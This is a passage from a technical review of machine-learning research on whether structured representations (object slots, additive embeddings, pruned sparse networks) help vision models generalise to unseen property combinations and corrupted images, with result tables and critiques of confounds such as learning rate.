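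The other repair changes the training data. Liang and colleagues added pictures that show one coordinate at a time, with a vertical stripe for each x and a horizontal stripe for each y, or 56 stripes for a 28 × 28 image. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at the right point in the missing corner, although it had never seen two stripes together. Adding some ordinary spots from outside the corner taught it to turn the crossing into a spot.

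Adding stripes greatly reduced the amount of data needed. For an image N pixels wide, about 2N stripes and 7N spots were enough for 90% accuracy in the position, or roughly 250 images when N is 28. With spots alone, the number of images needed grew roughly as N³, so doubling the image's width would require about eight times as much data instead of twice as much.

Both repairs make the network express each coordinate as an image before combining them, and both require knowing the factors in advance. It is unclear how the second repair would work for the shape errors in dSprites, because a stripe can show x without y, but a heart can't be drawn without also giving it a position.

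*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) repeated the test with a missing centre. Convolutional decoders failed again, and deeper ones did relatively worse. But a decoder that builds its weights from reusable parts kept its error low across the whole picture.

### Encoder, decoder or readout

Decoders can fail on unseen combinations even when experiments supply them with the true factors. Experiments with labelled encoders and with a frozen, fully trained decoder show that encoders can fail too. A model that must encode and reconstruct new combinations therefore needs both its encoder and its decoder to generalise, and improving only one may help little. For example, *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that a more disentangled instruction encoder barely improved an image generator's accuracy on unseen combinations.

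The tests with frozen encoders are harder to interpret because they combine an encoder with a readout. Lippl and Stachenfeld showed that a readout can fail even on an ideal representation, so an accuracy of zero in Mahon and colleagues' study does not prove that the encoder lost the shape or the size.

*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) changes how the network combines factors. It adapts the property-swapping task and introduces a layer that explicitly ties each value to its property, such as red to colour. On combinations missing from training, including some with interacting factors, this layer had a lower error than ordinary attention or a residual network. But the paper tests only a single layer, and it supplies the factor values by hand instead of having the network extract them from images.

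*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) uses images more complex than those in dSprites. It reports that a decoder that limits how parts of the representation interact brings significant gains on new combinations. The images are still synthetic, however. With ordinary photographs, researchers don't know every factor in every training image, so they can't be sure that a combination is new.

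This requirement limits what all these experiments can show. Their images have a handful of factors, usually sampled independently, and most of the networks are small and trained from scratch. Removing every square from half the picture also eliminates those combinations completely, whereas a large photo collection is more likely to contain a few examples of many odd combinations. A network might learn from those few examples how shape and position interact. Or it might only learn to blend more neighbouring examples, which could look like the ability to combine factors in a test on photographs.

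## Pretrained vision models: object slots and additive embeddings

Most of the networks discussed so far were small and trained from scratch on simple pictures. The encoders in wide use today are pretrained on huge photo collections. DINO models learn from the images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP models learn to match images with captions. Nobody can list every combination in the pretraining data, but researchers can still choose which combinations to use when they train a readout on top of the encoder.

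Researchers have studied two kinds of structure in pretrained vision models. One is a separate vector for each object in a scene. The other is linear factorization, where an embedding is the sum of several vectors, one for each property.

### Questions about unseen objects

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate vectors for objects help with new combinations. They trained readouts to answer questions about rendered scenes of three to six objects from three visual worlds. CLEVRTex combines eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials into 192 possible objects, such as a small teapot of rusty metal. Super-CLEVR has 2,688 possible vehicles, and MOVi-C has 108 everyday objects.

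In each world the researchers reserved 20% of the possible objects for testing. They made three training sets, with 80% (easy), 40% (medium) and 20% (hard) of the possible objects. Super-CLEVR was too easy at these proportions, so they used 10%, 5% and 1% for it instead. Every training set had 40,000 images, with about 42 questions per image. Each answer was yes, no, a number or a property.

DINOv2 turns an image into 256 vectors, one for each small patch. The object-centric version adds a module called Slot Attention, which condenses these into seven slots, enough for six objects and the background. It divides each patch's weight among the slots according to how well the patch matches each one, updates each slot from its weighted patches, and repeats this three times. The module learns by reconstructing the DINOv2 vectors from the slots, without object labels. The readout, a transformer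 with two layers (small) or five (large), receives the question along with the image vectors.

Slots separate objects from each other, but the test uses new combinations of properties within one object. A slot for the rusty teapot may still mix shape, size and material. The theorem on object slots covers new combinations of whole objects, so it doesn't predict success on this test.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on scenes made of unseen CLEVRTex objects:

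| Input besides the question | Small readout: easy | Medium | Hard | Large readout: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.1 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| DINOv2, 256 vectors | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| DINOv2, compressed to 7 | 68.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 |
| Slots, 7 vectors | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| Slots, expanded to 256 | 69.6 | 68.7 | 51.0 | 79.5 | 70.1 | 54.0 |
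| True object properties | 94.6 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |

With the small readout, replacing DINOv2's 256 vectors with slots raised accuracy by 7.0, 12.3 and 5.6 points on the easy, medium and hard sets (the table's rounded figures give 12.4 for medium). With the large readout, it lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on the easy set and raised it by 3.0 points on the medium set and 0.1 on the hard set.

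Slots helped much less in the other two worlds. With the small readout, the changes ranged from −0.3 to +1.6 points, and with the large one, from −3.5 to +0.4. SigLIP2 and its slot version showed a similar pattern, except that on Super-CLEVR with the large readout, the version without slots was 0.8 points ahead even on the hard set.

### Is it the slots or the size?

Seven slots are a much smaller input than 256 patch vectors, so the original comparison changes size as well as structure. Kapl and colleagues therefore added a layer that compresses DINOv2's output to seven vectors or expands the slots to 256, and trained it together with the readout. With seven vectors, slots scored higher in every column, by up to 17 points. With 256, they were clearly ahead only on the medium set with the small readout, and they scored lower in all three columns with the large readout.

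The extra layer itself seems to lower accuracy, since expanding the slots did so in every column despite removing nothing from the input. Each matched comparison therefore puts whichever representation passes through the layer at a disadvantage, and the true difference between the representations probably lies between the two results. Simple clustering of the patches into seven groups did far worse than slots, so shrinking the input is not enough to produce the gains.

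The slot module also trained for 300,000 steps on the rendered images while DINOv2 stayed frozen, so some of the gain may come from this additional training. On the other hand, seven slots may have been too few. With 11 slots and the large readout, accuracy on CLEVRTex was 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8%. These figures are above DINOv2's on all three sets, including the easy one, where seven slots had done worse than DINOv2.

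Training the readout on slots also takes less computation, because each step on DINOv2's 256 vectors takes about four times as much. On the easy Super-CLEVR set, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times the computation to match the best accuracy with slots, and finished 3.5 points ahead after three times the computation. On the hard set, it did not match the accuracy with slots. These figures exclude the computation used to train the slot module, which matters less if many tasks reuse the same slots.

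### When the true properties are not enough

The last row of the table comes from an oracle, a readout that receives the true properties of every visible object. Its input perfectly separates both objects and properties, and nothing is missing. On familiar CLEVRTex objects, the large oracle readout scored at least 99.6% with every training set. On unseen objects, it scored 99.2% when trained on the easy set, 97.5% with the medium set and 76.2% with the hard set. With the hard sets of Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C, it scored 67.0% and 78.8% on unseen objects.

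These failures must therefore come from the readout. Only 38 different objects appear in the hard CLEVRTex set, so at least 26 of the 64 pairs of shape and material are missing. A readout can fit such data by learning about particular objects, or by relying on coincidences such as a shape that only comes in leather. Lippl and Stachenfeld described failures of this kind for simpler learners. This readout has to find the object that a question describes and combine several facts about it, whereas the oracle readout of Schott and colleagues only had to copy one value at a time.

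With the large readout, moving from the easy to the medium set lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for the oracle, 9.2 for the slots and 15.1 for DINOv2. The oracle's small drop shows that the medium set still contains enough variety for a readout to learn the task, so most of the encoders' loss there must come from the information they supply or how hard it is to read. Slots also helped most on this set. On the hard set, the two encoders scored almost the same, and even perfect separation would leave almost a quarter of the answers wrong.

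Slots also scored far below the oracle on the medium set, at 73.3% against 97.5%. On MOVi-C with the large readout, DINOv2 and its slots both fell from roughly 80% on familiar objects to between 54% and 60% on unseen ones, where using the question alone gave about 48%. Since neither handles the new objects well, differences of a point between them are weak evidence that one generalizes better.

### One strange object or a strange scene

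An earlier study suggests that slots limit the damage from an unfamiliar object mostly by protecting the representations of other objects in the scene. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) trained 250 models from scratch on five sets of synthetic scenes. Four of the methods use slots, and two are VAEs that represent the whole scene in a single vector. A small readout then predicted each object's properties from its slot.

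In one group of tests, the researchers made a single object out of distribution by giving it a new colour, painting it in the style of Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or adding a triangle to scenes that had never contained one. The models could usually still separate the objects, and predictions for the unchanged objects were about as accurate as before. Predictions for the changed object were often much worse.

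The researchers did not test the readout on the new colour or shape itself, so the errors were in the object's other properties, such as the shape of an object with an unfamiliar colour. A slot may therefore stop an unfamiliar object from affecting how other objects are represented without separating that object's colour from its shape. That would also explain why slots do not solve the problem of unseen property combinations in the later study.

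Retraining the readout on images with the changed object brought no clear improvement. The encoder had evidently lost the information or scrambled it too badly to recover, as in the OOD2 tests on the robot finger.

Changes to the whole scene had less predictable effects. Covering part of the image with a grey square, or including more objects than the training images had, only slightly impaired the separation of objects. Cropping the image and enlarging what remained often impaired it badly. Property predictions often got worse under these changes, and retraining the readout helped only a little.

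The VAEs predicted many properties so poorly on familiar scenes that the researchers could not tell how much a shift worsened their predictions. The study therefore shows how slots behave under a shift, but gives little evidence that a single-vector representation of equal quality would do worse.

### Additive structure in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* also measures how closely existing encoders match the additive, perpendicular geometry in its theorem. It covers about 30 versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, with between 22 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The images come from dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, a set of rendered animals that vary in background, size and texture.

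The measurement takes four steps:

1. Train a linear readout for each concept, and keep only the directions of the embedding that these readouts use.
2. Rescale the result so that every direction has the same variance. Otherwise one dominant concept could produce a high score by itself.
3. Average the embeddings of all red images to get a vector for red, measured from the overall mean, and do the same for every other concept value.
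4. Add up the vectors for each image's concept values, and compute the R² between these sums and the actual embeddings.

The pretrained models scored about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the dataset. An untrained CLIP network with random weights scored 0.12 to 0.42 and was below the pretrained models on every dataset. Directions for different concepts were also close to perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the untrained network. (A cosine of 0 is a right angle.)

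An R² near 0.5 after the rescaling can come from an encoder that represents some concepts additively and hardly represents others, so it does not necessarily mean that every concept is roughly additive. One of the paper's illustrations is a two-dimensional embedding that encodes one concept but has only noise in place of the other. Its R² is 0.991 before the rescaling and 0.564 after it.

The researchers then trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models with higher additivity scores were more accurate on the unseen combinations in all three datasets. The relationship held when the readouts were trained on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, though it flattened where accuracy was already near its maximum. It also appeared when the researchers replaced the trained readouts with CLIP-style text descriptions such as "A picture of a small object".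 This let them extend the test to ImageNet-AO, which pairs adjectives and nouns in unusual ways.

### What else could produce the correlation

The result fits the theorem but, like the correlation with DCI scores in the robot study, it could reflect which encoders are better overall, since the models differ in size, training method and training data. The untrained network shows that having many dimensions is not enough, but comparing it with the trained models doesn't separate the effect of additivity from the effects of everything else that training improves.

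The additivity score adds to the problem. If an encoder barely represents an animal's texture, the texture readout will pick out directions that are mostly noise. This lowers both the additivity score and the accuracy on texture, for familiar and new combinations alike. A fairer test would relate additivity to how much accuracy drops from familiar to new combinations.

The paper's counterexamples show that a high additivity score is also not necessary for success. The correlation makes additivity a plausible indicator of how a pretrained encoder will handle new combinations. Showing that additivity is a cause would require changing an encoder's additivity without changing the information it encodes.

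### More images or more combinations

The variety of the training data is another possible common cause. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied it directly. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, to recognise two properties such as colour and shape. Each property had n values, and each value was paired with k values of the other during training, so the network saw nk of the n² possible combinations.

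With three values per property and two combinations per value, accuracy was nearly perfect on combinations seen in training and usually much lower on unseen ones. For instance, accuracy in recognising handwritten digits dropped by about 78% when the combination of digit and colour was new. The network did better when the researchers increased the number of values or the number of combinations. Increasing the number of values helped even when the total number of images stayed the same.

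Even with four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% on unseen combinations. But this experiment used n = 3 and k = 1, so each colour appeared with exactly one shape, and more images of the same pairs cannot separate colour from shape. The result settles the question for perfectly correlated data, but the experiment didn't test whether more images would help once each value appears in several combinations.

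The study also tracked the network's internal structure as the share of combinations in training rose:

| Combinations in training | What a linear readout can recover | Additivity | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Less than 80% of concept values | Little | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | Nearly all concept values | Beginning to appear | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | Nearly all concept values | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

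For the second column, the researchers trained new readouts on images of every combination. At moderate variety, the network already encoded the information, but not in a form that let a readout trained on some combinations work on others.

This experiment changes only the training combinations and keeps the architecture the same, so it is good evidence that variety improves accuracy and additivity. It cannot show that accuracy improves because additivity does. The accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated, because Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its performance on the test images.

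Adding combinations also brings the training data closer to the test data. A CLEVRTex object has 16 possible neighbours that differ from it in one property. If the split is random, about 13 of an unseen object's neighbours are in the easy training set, but only about three are in the hard one. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) examined this closeness in a benchmark of more than 5,000 trained models. They varied how many properties a test combination had to share with its nearest training combination while, they report, keeping the amount and variety of training data fixed. Accuracy generally rose with the number of shared properties. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models were almost perfect when at least two properties matched, but struggled when the test included combinations with only one match.

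### Changing the network while the data stay fixed

Camposampiero and colleagues also tested whether structure helps when the data do not change. They trained a separate network for each property, so that errors in predicting colour could not alter the network for shape. These networks beat the strongest standard architecture by 21.38% on average, but they add three to six times the original network's total number of parameters.

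A smaller design gives each property its own first layer and final classifier but shares the network in between. It adds 6.4% to 16% to the number of parameters. On MPI3D, an ordinary ResNet-18 got every property right for 41.6% of unseen combinations, the partly shared design for 54.0%, and fully separate networks for 70.8%. On CLEVR, a set of scenes with simple solids, the figures were 24.7%, 54.3% and 54.0%, respectively.

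This is stronger evidence that structure helps than the survey's correlation, because the researchers changed the architecture and kept the training data the same. The smaller design also adds few parameters, so size alone is unlikely to explain the gains. However, the structure is in how the networks learn from labels for every property. Nothing forces a separate shape network to ignore colour, so the gains don't prove that its representation is disentangled.

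The two studies' results on pretraining conflict. In the benchmark, networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, generally did worse on new combinations than networks trained from scratch. In the 2025 experiments by Uselis and colleagues, all the pretrained encoders did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. In the benchmark, the whole pretrained network was retrained on the limited combinations, while Uselis and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a readout. Retraining might damage structure that a frozen encoder keeps, but this explanation is untested, and the studies also used different datasets and comparison networks.

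### When structure can replace data

Slots are most useful when the readout is small or its training data are limited. On MOVi-C, Kapl and colleagues varied the easy training set from 1,024 to 40,000 images. Slots did better at every size with the small readout, and DINOv2 overtook them with the large readout only at 40,000 images. Across all three worlds, a large and varied training set and a large readout usually made slots unnecessary for accuracy, although they still saved computation.

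Variety mattered more than the number of images in these experiments too. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the easy set as with all 40,000 from the medium one. Someone choosing between more images of familiar objects and fewer images of new ones will usually do better with the new ones. If the combinations are as sparse as in the hard set, slots offer little, because the readout can't learn the task reliably even when given the true properties.

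Additive embeddings could reduce the training data needed by far more. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the embeddings are perfectly additive and the concept vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear readout that generalises to all the others. For two properties with ten values each, that is 20 combinations out of 100. They tested this on pretrained encoders by estimating the concept vectors from two combinations per value. The best encoder recognised at least one property in each dataset with over 90% accuracy on unseen combinations. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but no encoder was reliable on every property.

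Although the readout needs less data, the encoder may already have been trained on the data saved. In the networks trained from scratch, strong additivity appeared only after training on more than three-quarters of the combinations. Web-scale pretraining doesn't guarantee such coverage. LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as a melted apple. An encoder trained on it could be additive for colours and common objects but not for rarer properties, so a user would need to test the properties that matter for the task.

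## Training comparisons: are networks with few weights more robust?

Besides having sparse representations, a network can have sparse weights, meaning that it has few connections. This might make it more robust by leaving it less room to store quirks of the training data. But it might also make it less robust, because weights that look redundant on familiar images may be needed for unusual ones.

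Engineers remove weights mainly to save memory and computing time, so most studies look for hidden drawbacks. They usually test the networks on artificially corrupted photographs. CIFAR-10-C, for example, takes the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C does the same with ImageNet. These corruptions change how a scene turns into pixels, so the earlier theorems about new combinations don't cover them.

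### How to remove most of a network's weights

Magnitude pruning has four steps:

1. Train the full network.
2. Rank the weights by absolute value and set the smallest ones to zero.
3. Train the remaining weights further to recover the lost accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until few enough weights remain.

At 90% sparsity, a tenth of the weights remain. Gradual magnitude pruning trains and prunes the network in one run, removing a few more weights at regular intervals.

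The lottery-ticket procedure changes step 3. It is based on Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's 2018 hypothesis that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from its original starting values. After each round of pruning, the procedure therefore resets the surviving weights to their values at or near the start of training, then trains the network again. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, 13 rounds leave 0.8¹³, or about 5.5%, of the original weights. A variant called learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained weights but resets the learning rate (the size of each training step) to its high early value.

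### What average accuracy hides

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pictures, and only 100 of them show red hearts. Pruning leaves accuracy on the other pictures unchanged but ruins it on red hearts:

| Network | Other pictures | Red hearts | Overall, 1% red hearts | Overall, 50% red hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 95% | 80% | 94.85% | 87.5% |
| Pruned | 95% | 20% | 94.25% | 57.5% |

On the original test set, pruning seems to cost 0.6 percentage points. If red hearts become common, it costs 30.

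Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for this pattern in real networks in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each of several sparsity levels, using gradual magnitude pruning. Average accuracy fell from 76.7% with all the weights to 75.9% at 50% sparsity and 72.6% at 90%. At 90% sparsity, 637 of the 1,000 classes did significantly better or worse than the overall change would predict. Among those classes, the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

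The researchers also picked out images for which the most common prediction changed after pruning. At 90% sparsity, these made up 10.3% of the test set. They were hard even before pruning, and unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues connect them to the "long tail" of infrequent examples, but people who inspected the images also judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and that 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. Some of what the pruned networks lost may have been memorised labels for images with no clearly correct label.

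Pruning reduced accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones, but only slightly more when the brightness changed and much more when the image was noisy. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 5.3% on clean images, 7.7% on images with altered brightness, and 40.1% on images with shot noise, a kind of graininess. These drops are relative to the unpruned networks' accuracy on the same images, so a 40% drop would take an accuracy of 30% down to 18%.

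### How much a network can lose

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked how far one can prune before accuracy suffers. Their "prune potential" is the largest percentage of a network that one can remove while its error rises by no more than half a percentage point. They removed either single weights or whole filters, which are groups of weights that together detect one pattern:

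| Network and training data | Weights, clean images | Weights, corrupted | Filters, clean images | Filters, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 85.4 | 66.3 |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 | 13.7 | 13.5 |

The figures for corrupted images are averages over many corruptions. For three kinds of noise, ResNet20's prune potential fell almost to zero, so nearly any pruning pushed the error past the threshold. Because the threshold is strict, this drop exaggerates the harm. The extra error from pruning ResNet20 under corruption reached roughly 2 to 3 percentage points.

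Liebenwein and colleagues then added nine of the corruptions to the training images. ResNet20 regained much of its prune potential on the held-out corruptions, though not on all of them. But these belonged to the same four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) as the corruptions used in training, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds of shift. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur.

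### Pruned networks that gained robustness

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) blamed the earlier losses on unsuitable pruning methods. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10 at sparsities from 50% to 95%. Pruning once and then fine-tuning, or pruning gradually, made networks less accurate than unpruned ones on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, especially at high sparsity. The lottery-ticket procedure and learning-rate rewinding moderately improved accuracy on these images, and clean accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

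The largest gains came from methods that leave the weights of a large random network unchanged and learn only which connections to delete. These methods sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on uncorrupted images, and at high sparsity they worked better in larger networks. To check that the gains didn't depend on the particular corruptions, the researchers added wave patterns to the images, one spatial frequency at a time. In one network at 80% sparsity, deleting connections from random weights reduced the error by up to 50 percentage points at some frequencies, while fine-tuning or gradual pruning raised it by as much as 10.

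The researchers also tested the components of learning-rate rewinding by adding them one at a time. At 95% sparsity, pruning a network all at once and then fine-tuning it for longer gave a score of 70.9% on CIFAR-10-C. Returning the learning rate to its early value raised the score to 72.6%, and also spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%.

Each round is nearly a complete training run, though. The larger unpruned networks trained for 160 epochs, or passes through the data. The pruned networks then went through thirteen more rounds, each returning to epoch 12 and adding 148 epochs, for a total of 160 + 13 × 148 = 2,084. Isolating the effect of sparsity would require giving an unpruned network the same restarts.

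The pruning method cannot explain the whole disagreement either. Liebenwein and colleagues also retrained in full after each round with the original learning-rate schedule, which amounts to learning-rate rewinding, and they still found losses. Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that network size matters, because they expect gains only in networks with plenty of spare weights. That fits the small loss in WRN16-8, but VGG16 also had many spare weights, since it could shed 98% of them on clean images, and it lost much more under corruption. The choice of measure probably matters too. With average accuracy, a gain on blurred images can offset a loss on noisy ones, whereas prune potential barely reflects gains.

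*A Winning Hand* shows that a large enough random network very probably contains a sparse network that closely approximates a given dense one. A sparse network can therefore be about as robust as a dense one, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be more robust.

### Removing a spurious cue

Pruning might help more directly against a spurious correlation, by deleting the connections that carry the misleading cue. In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) found that networks relying on a spurious correlation still contain subnetworks that do not. They also report that some subnetwork can do better than the full network on out-of-distribution data, and propose a method for selecting one. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues added a limit on the number of weights to invariant risk minimization, which looks for predictors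 that work equally well in several training environments. The limit is meant to leave less room for spurious features.

Whether pruning makes a network more robust depends on which weights it removes. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, but a weight's size is no guide to whether it serves colour or shape. In a network trained on red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, the connections for colour could easily be the largest, and pruning would then keep them.

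### Flat minima and newer pruning methods

Newer methods are meant to preserve robustness by combining pruning with a search for flat minima. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise its loss. Setting a small weight to zero is one such change, so pruning should raise the loss less at a flat minimum. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for flat minima by reducing the highest loss within a radius ρ of the current weights.

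Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) build this search into pruning in *SAFE*. Their method gradually pulls the weights towards the nearest sparse network during training. They report that the resulting networks are robust to wrong training labels and noisy images.

Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, address a weakness of SAM during pruning. If the radius stays fixed, the average change per original weight shrinks roughly in proportion to √(1 − s), where s is the sparsity. They therefore multiply the radius by 1/√(1 − s), which is about 3.2 at 90% sparsity. They also rank each weight by its size times its squared gradient, where the squared gradient is a rough estimate of how sharply the loss curves in that direction. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 90% sparsity. ImageNet-100 is a subset with 100 classes, and a final C marks corrupted images:

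| Pruning method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 78.2 | 53.4 | 82.9 | 44.6 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 93.6 | 75.5 | 46.3 | 80.9 | 39.6 |
| Hessian-aware pruning | 95.8 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 80.6 | 39.4 |
| AdaSAP | 89.6 | 67.7 | 37.7 | 72.3 | 31.3 |
| Ueno and colleagues | 96.1 | 77.7 | 51.2 | 82.8 | 43.2 |

The new method comes close to the unpruned network but doesn't beat it on any of the corrupted sets. On ImageNet-100-C it scores 1.4 points lower than the unpruned network, although it is almost as accurate on clean images. Hooker and colleagues found a similar hidden loss of accuracy, but a much larger one. At 80% sparsity, the gap on ImageNet-100-C is only 0.1 points.

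Despite the paper's title, most of the improvement seems to come from the choice of which weights to keep. With an ordinary version of SAM, the new ranking scored 42.9% on ImageNet-100-C at 90% sparsity, and adjusting the radius added only 0.3 points. Every network in the table, including the unpruned one, was trained with some form of SAM, so the comparison can't show how much flatness contributes.

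Adversarial attacks are a harsher test, because an attacker searches for a tiny change to an image that will cause an error. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (*S2AP*, 2025) pruned networks trained to resist such attacks. When they used an existing method called HYDRA and raised sparsity from 80% to 99%, a ResNet18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images barely changed (80.7% to 80.5%), but its accuracy under attack fell from 47.6% to 36.1%. With another method, HARP, accuracy under attack fell from 48.9% to 42.2%, with nearly all of the loss above 95% sparsity. Piras and colleagues' own addition, which applies flatness to the choice of which weights to keep, raised accuracy under attack by about one percentage point, but most of the decline remained.

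The results depend on the pruning method, the sparsity and the type of shift:

| Shift | Pruning method | Sparsity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | Gradual, by magnitude (Hooker and colleagues) | 90% | Accuracy 8% to 40% lower in relative terms |
| Corrupted images | By magnitude, with full retraining (Liebenwein and colleagues) | Varied | Networks tolerate less pruning than on clean images |
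| Corrupted images | Lottery ticket or learning-rate rewinding (Diffenderfer and colleagues) | 50% to 95% | Moderate gains, with much longer training |
| Corrupted images | Deleting connections from random weights (Diffenderfer and colleagues) | 50% to 95% | Larger gains, mainly in large networks |
| Corrupted images | By size and gradient, with SAM (Ueno and colleagues) | 90% | 0.5 to 2.2 points lower |
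| Spurious correlation | Selecting a suitable subnetwork (Zhang and colleagues) | Varied | Some subnetworks beat the full network |
| Adversarial attacks | HARP and HYDRA (Piras and colleagues) | 99%, compared with 80% | 7 to 11 points lower in ResNet18 |

A good method can remove up to 80% of a network's weights with almost no harm. Beyond 90%, accuracy on clean data becomes a poor measure of what the network has lost. Diffenderfer and colleagues found gains on corrupted images in tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using networks that are small by 2026 standards.

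### The learning-rate confound

Even where prunable networks are more robust, sparsity may not be the reason. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows that a large learning rate can produce both properties. In Colored MNIST, one of the paper's datasets, each handwritten digit has its own colour in all but 2.5% of the training images. In the test images, colour doesn't help identify the digit.

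The researchers trained dense networks at different learning rates and measured their accuracy on the test images. They then removed 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of each network's neurons or filters, and calculated the average share of its accuracy that remained. For ResNet18, test accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% across learning rates, and the remaining share ranged from 0.25 to 0.77. Both generally rose with the learning rate. The pattern held across several datasets and architectures, although accuracy varied by only 3.4 points in a simple fully connected network.

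The more prunable networks resisted the spurious cue better, though all the networks were dense when the researchers measured their robustness. The learning rate had affected both properties, so this correlation doesn't show that needing few weights makes a network robust.

Barsbey and colleagues trace the robustness to the rare images that break the rule. Early in training, the network relies on colour and gets these images wrong. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes more confident, and the usual training loss is high for confident mistakes. Suppose there are two classes and 1,000 images, 25 of which break the rule, and the network's output for the class that matches the colour is always 2 higher than its output for the other class. Its loss is log(1 + e²) = 2.13 on each wrong answer and log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.13 on each right one, so the 25 rare images contribute 30% of the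 total. If the margin grows to 6, they contribute 98%. Training then changes the network mainly to get these images right, which requires using shape. This only works if the training data contain some images that break the rule.

In the paper's other experiments, robustness and prunability did not always occur together. On Colored MNIST, a version of SAM reached 91.0% accuracy, but the surviving share never rose above 0.52. On MNIST-CIFAR, where a digit serves as a misleading cue to the class of a photograph, surviving shares reached 0.77 with the same method, but accuracy never exceeded 34.1%. Varying the learning rate instead gave accuracies of up to 47.5%, with surviving shares no higher than 0.69.

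Sparse activity is not a convincing cause either. Accuracy and prunability began to rise at learning rates that were still too low to make activity sparser. Barsbey and colleagues conclude that sparse activity is a by-product of large learning rates, not the reason those rates help.

The confound may also affect the pruning studies. In Diffenderfer and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning kept the learning rate at its low final value, while both rewinding procedures returned it to a high one. Some of rewinding's advantage could come from this extra training at high rates. This is a conjecture, since corrupted images and spurious correlations are different problems. Still, a fair comparison of sparse and dense networks would need to match both learning rates and training length.

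### Language models with few weights

Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that compressed BERT-era language models, including pruned ones, were less robust on out-of-distribution text than the originals, despite similar accuracy on familiar text. This matches the negative results on images. Lee and colleagues also pruned large language models with SAFE, but they ran their common-noise tests on images.

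In November 2025, OpenAI researchers published work on transformers trained with most of their weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This makes the model itself sparse, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds sparse features in a dense model. The researchers wanted people to be able to trace the small circuit that performs a task, such as closing a quotation mark in code. They found that sparser weights made circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. We can't tell from this trade-off how such a model would cope with a distribution shift. To find out, one could train a sparse and a dense transformer to the same accuracy on familiar text and then compare them on unfamiliar text.

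## Probes on language models: do sparse features survive a shift?

An ordinary large language model is dense in both its weights and its activations, so researchers who want sparse features extract them after training, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If these features match the concepts the model uses, a probe trained on only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so should generalize better to unfamiliar text than a probe trained on the full activations.

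### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

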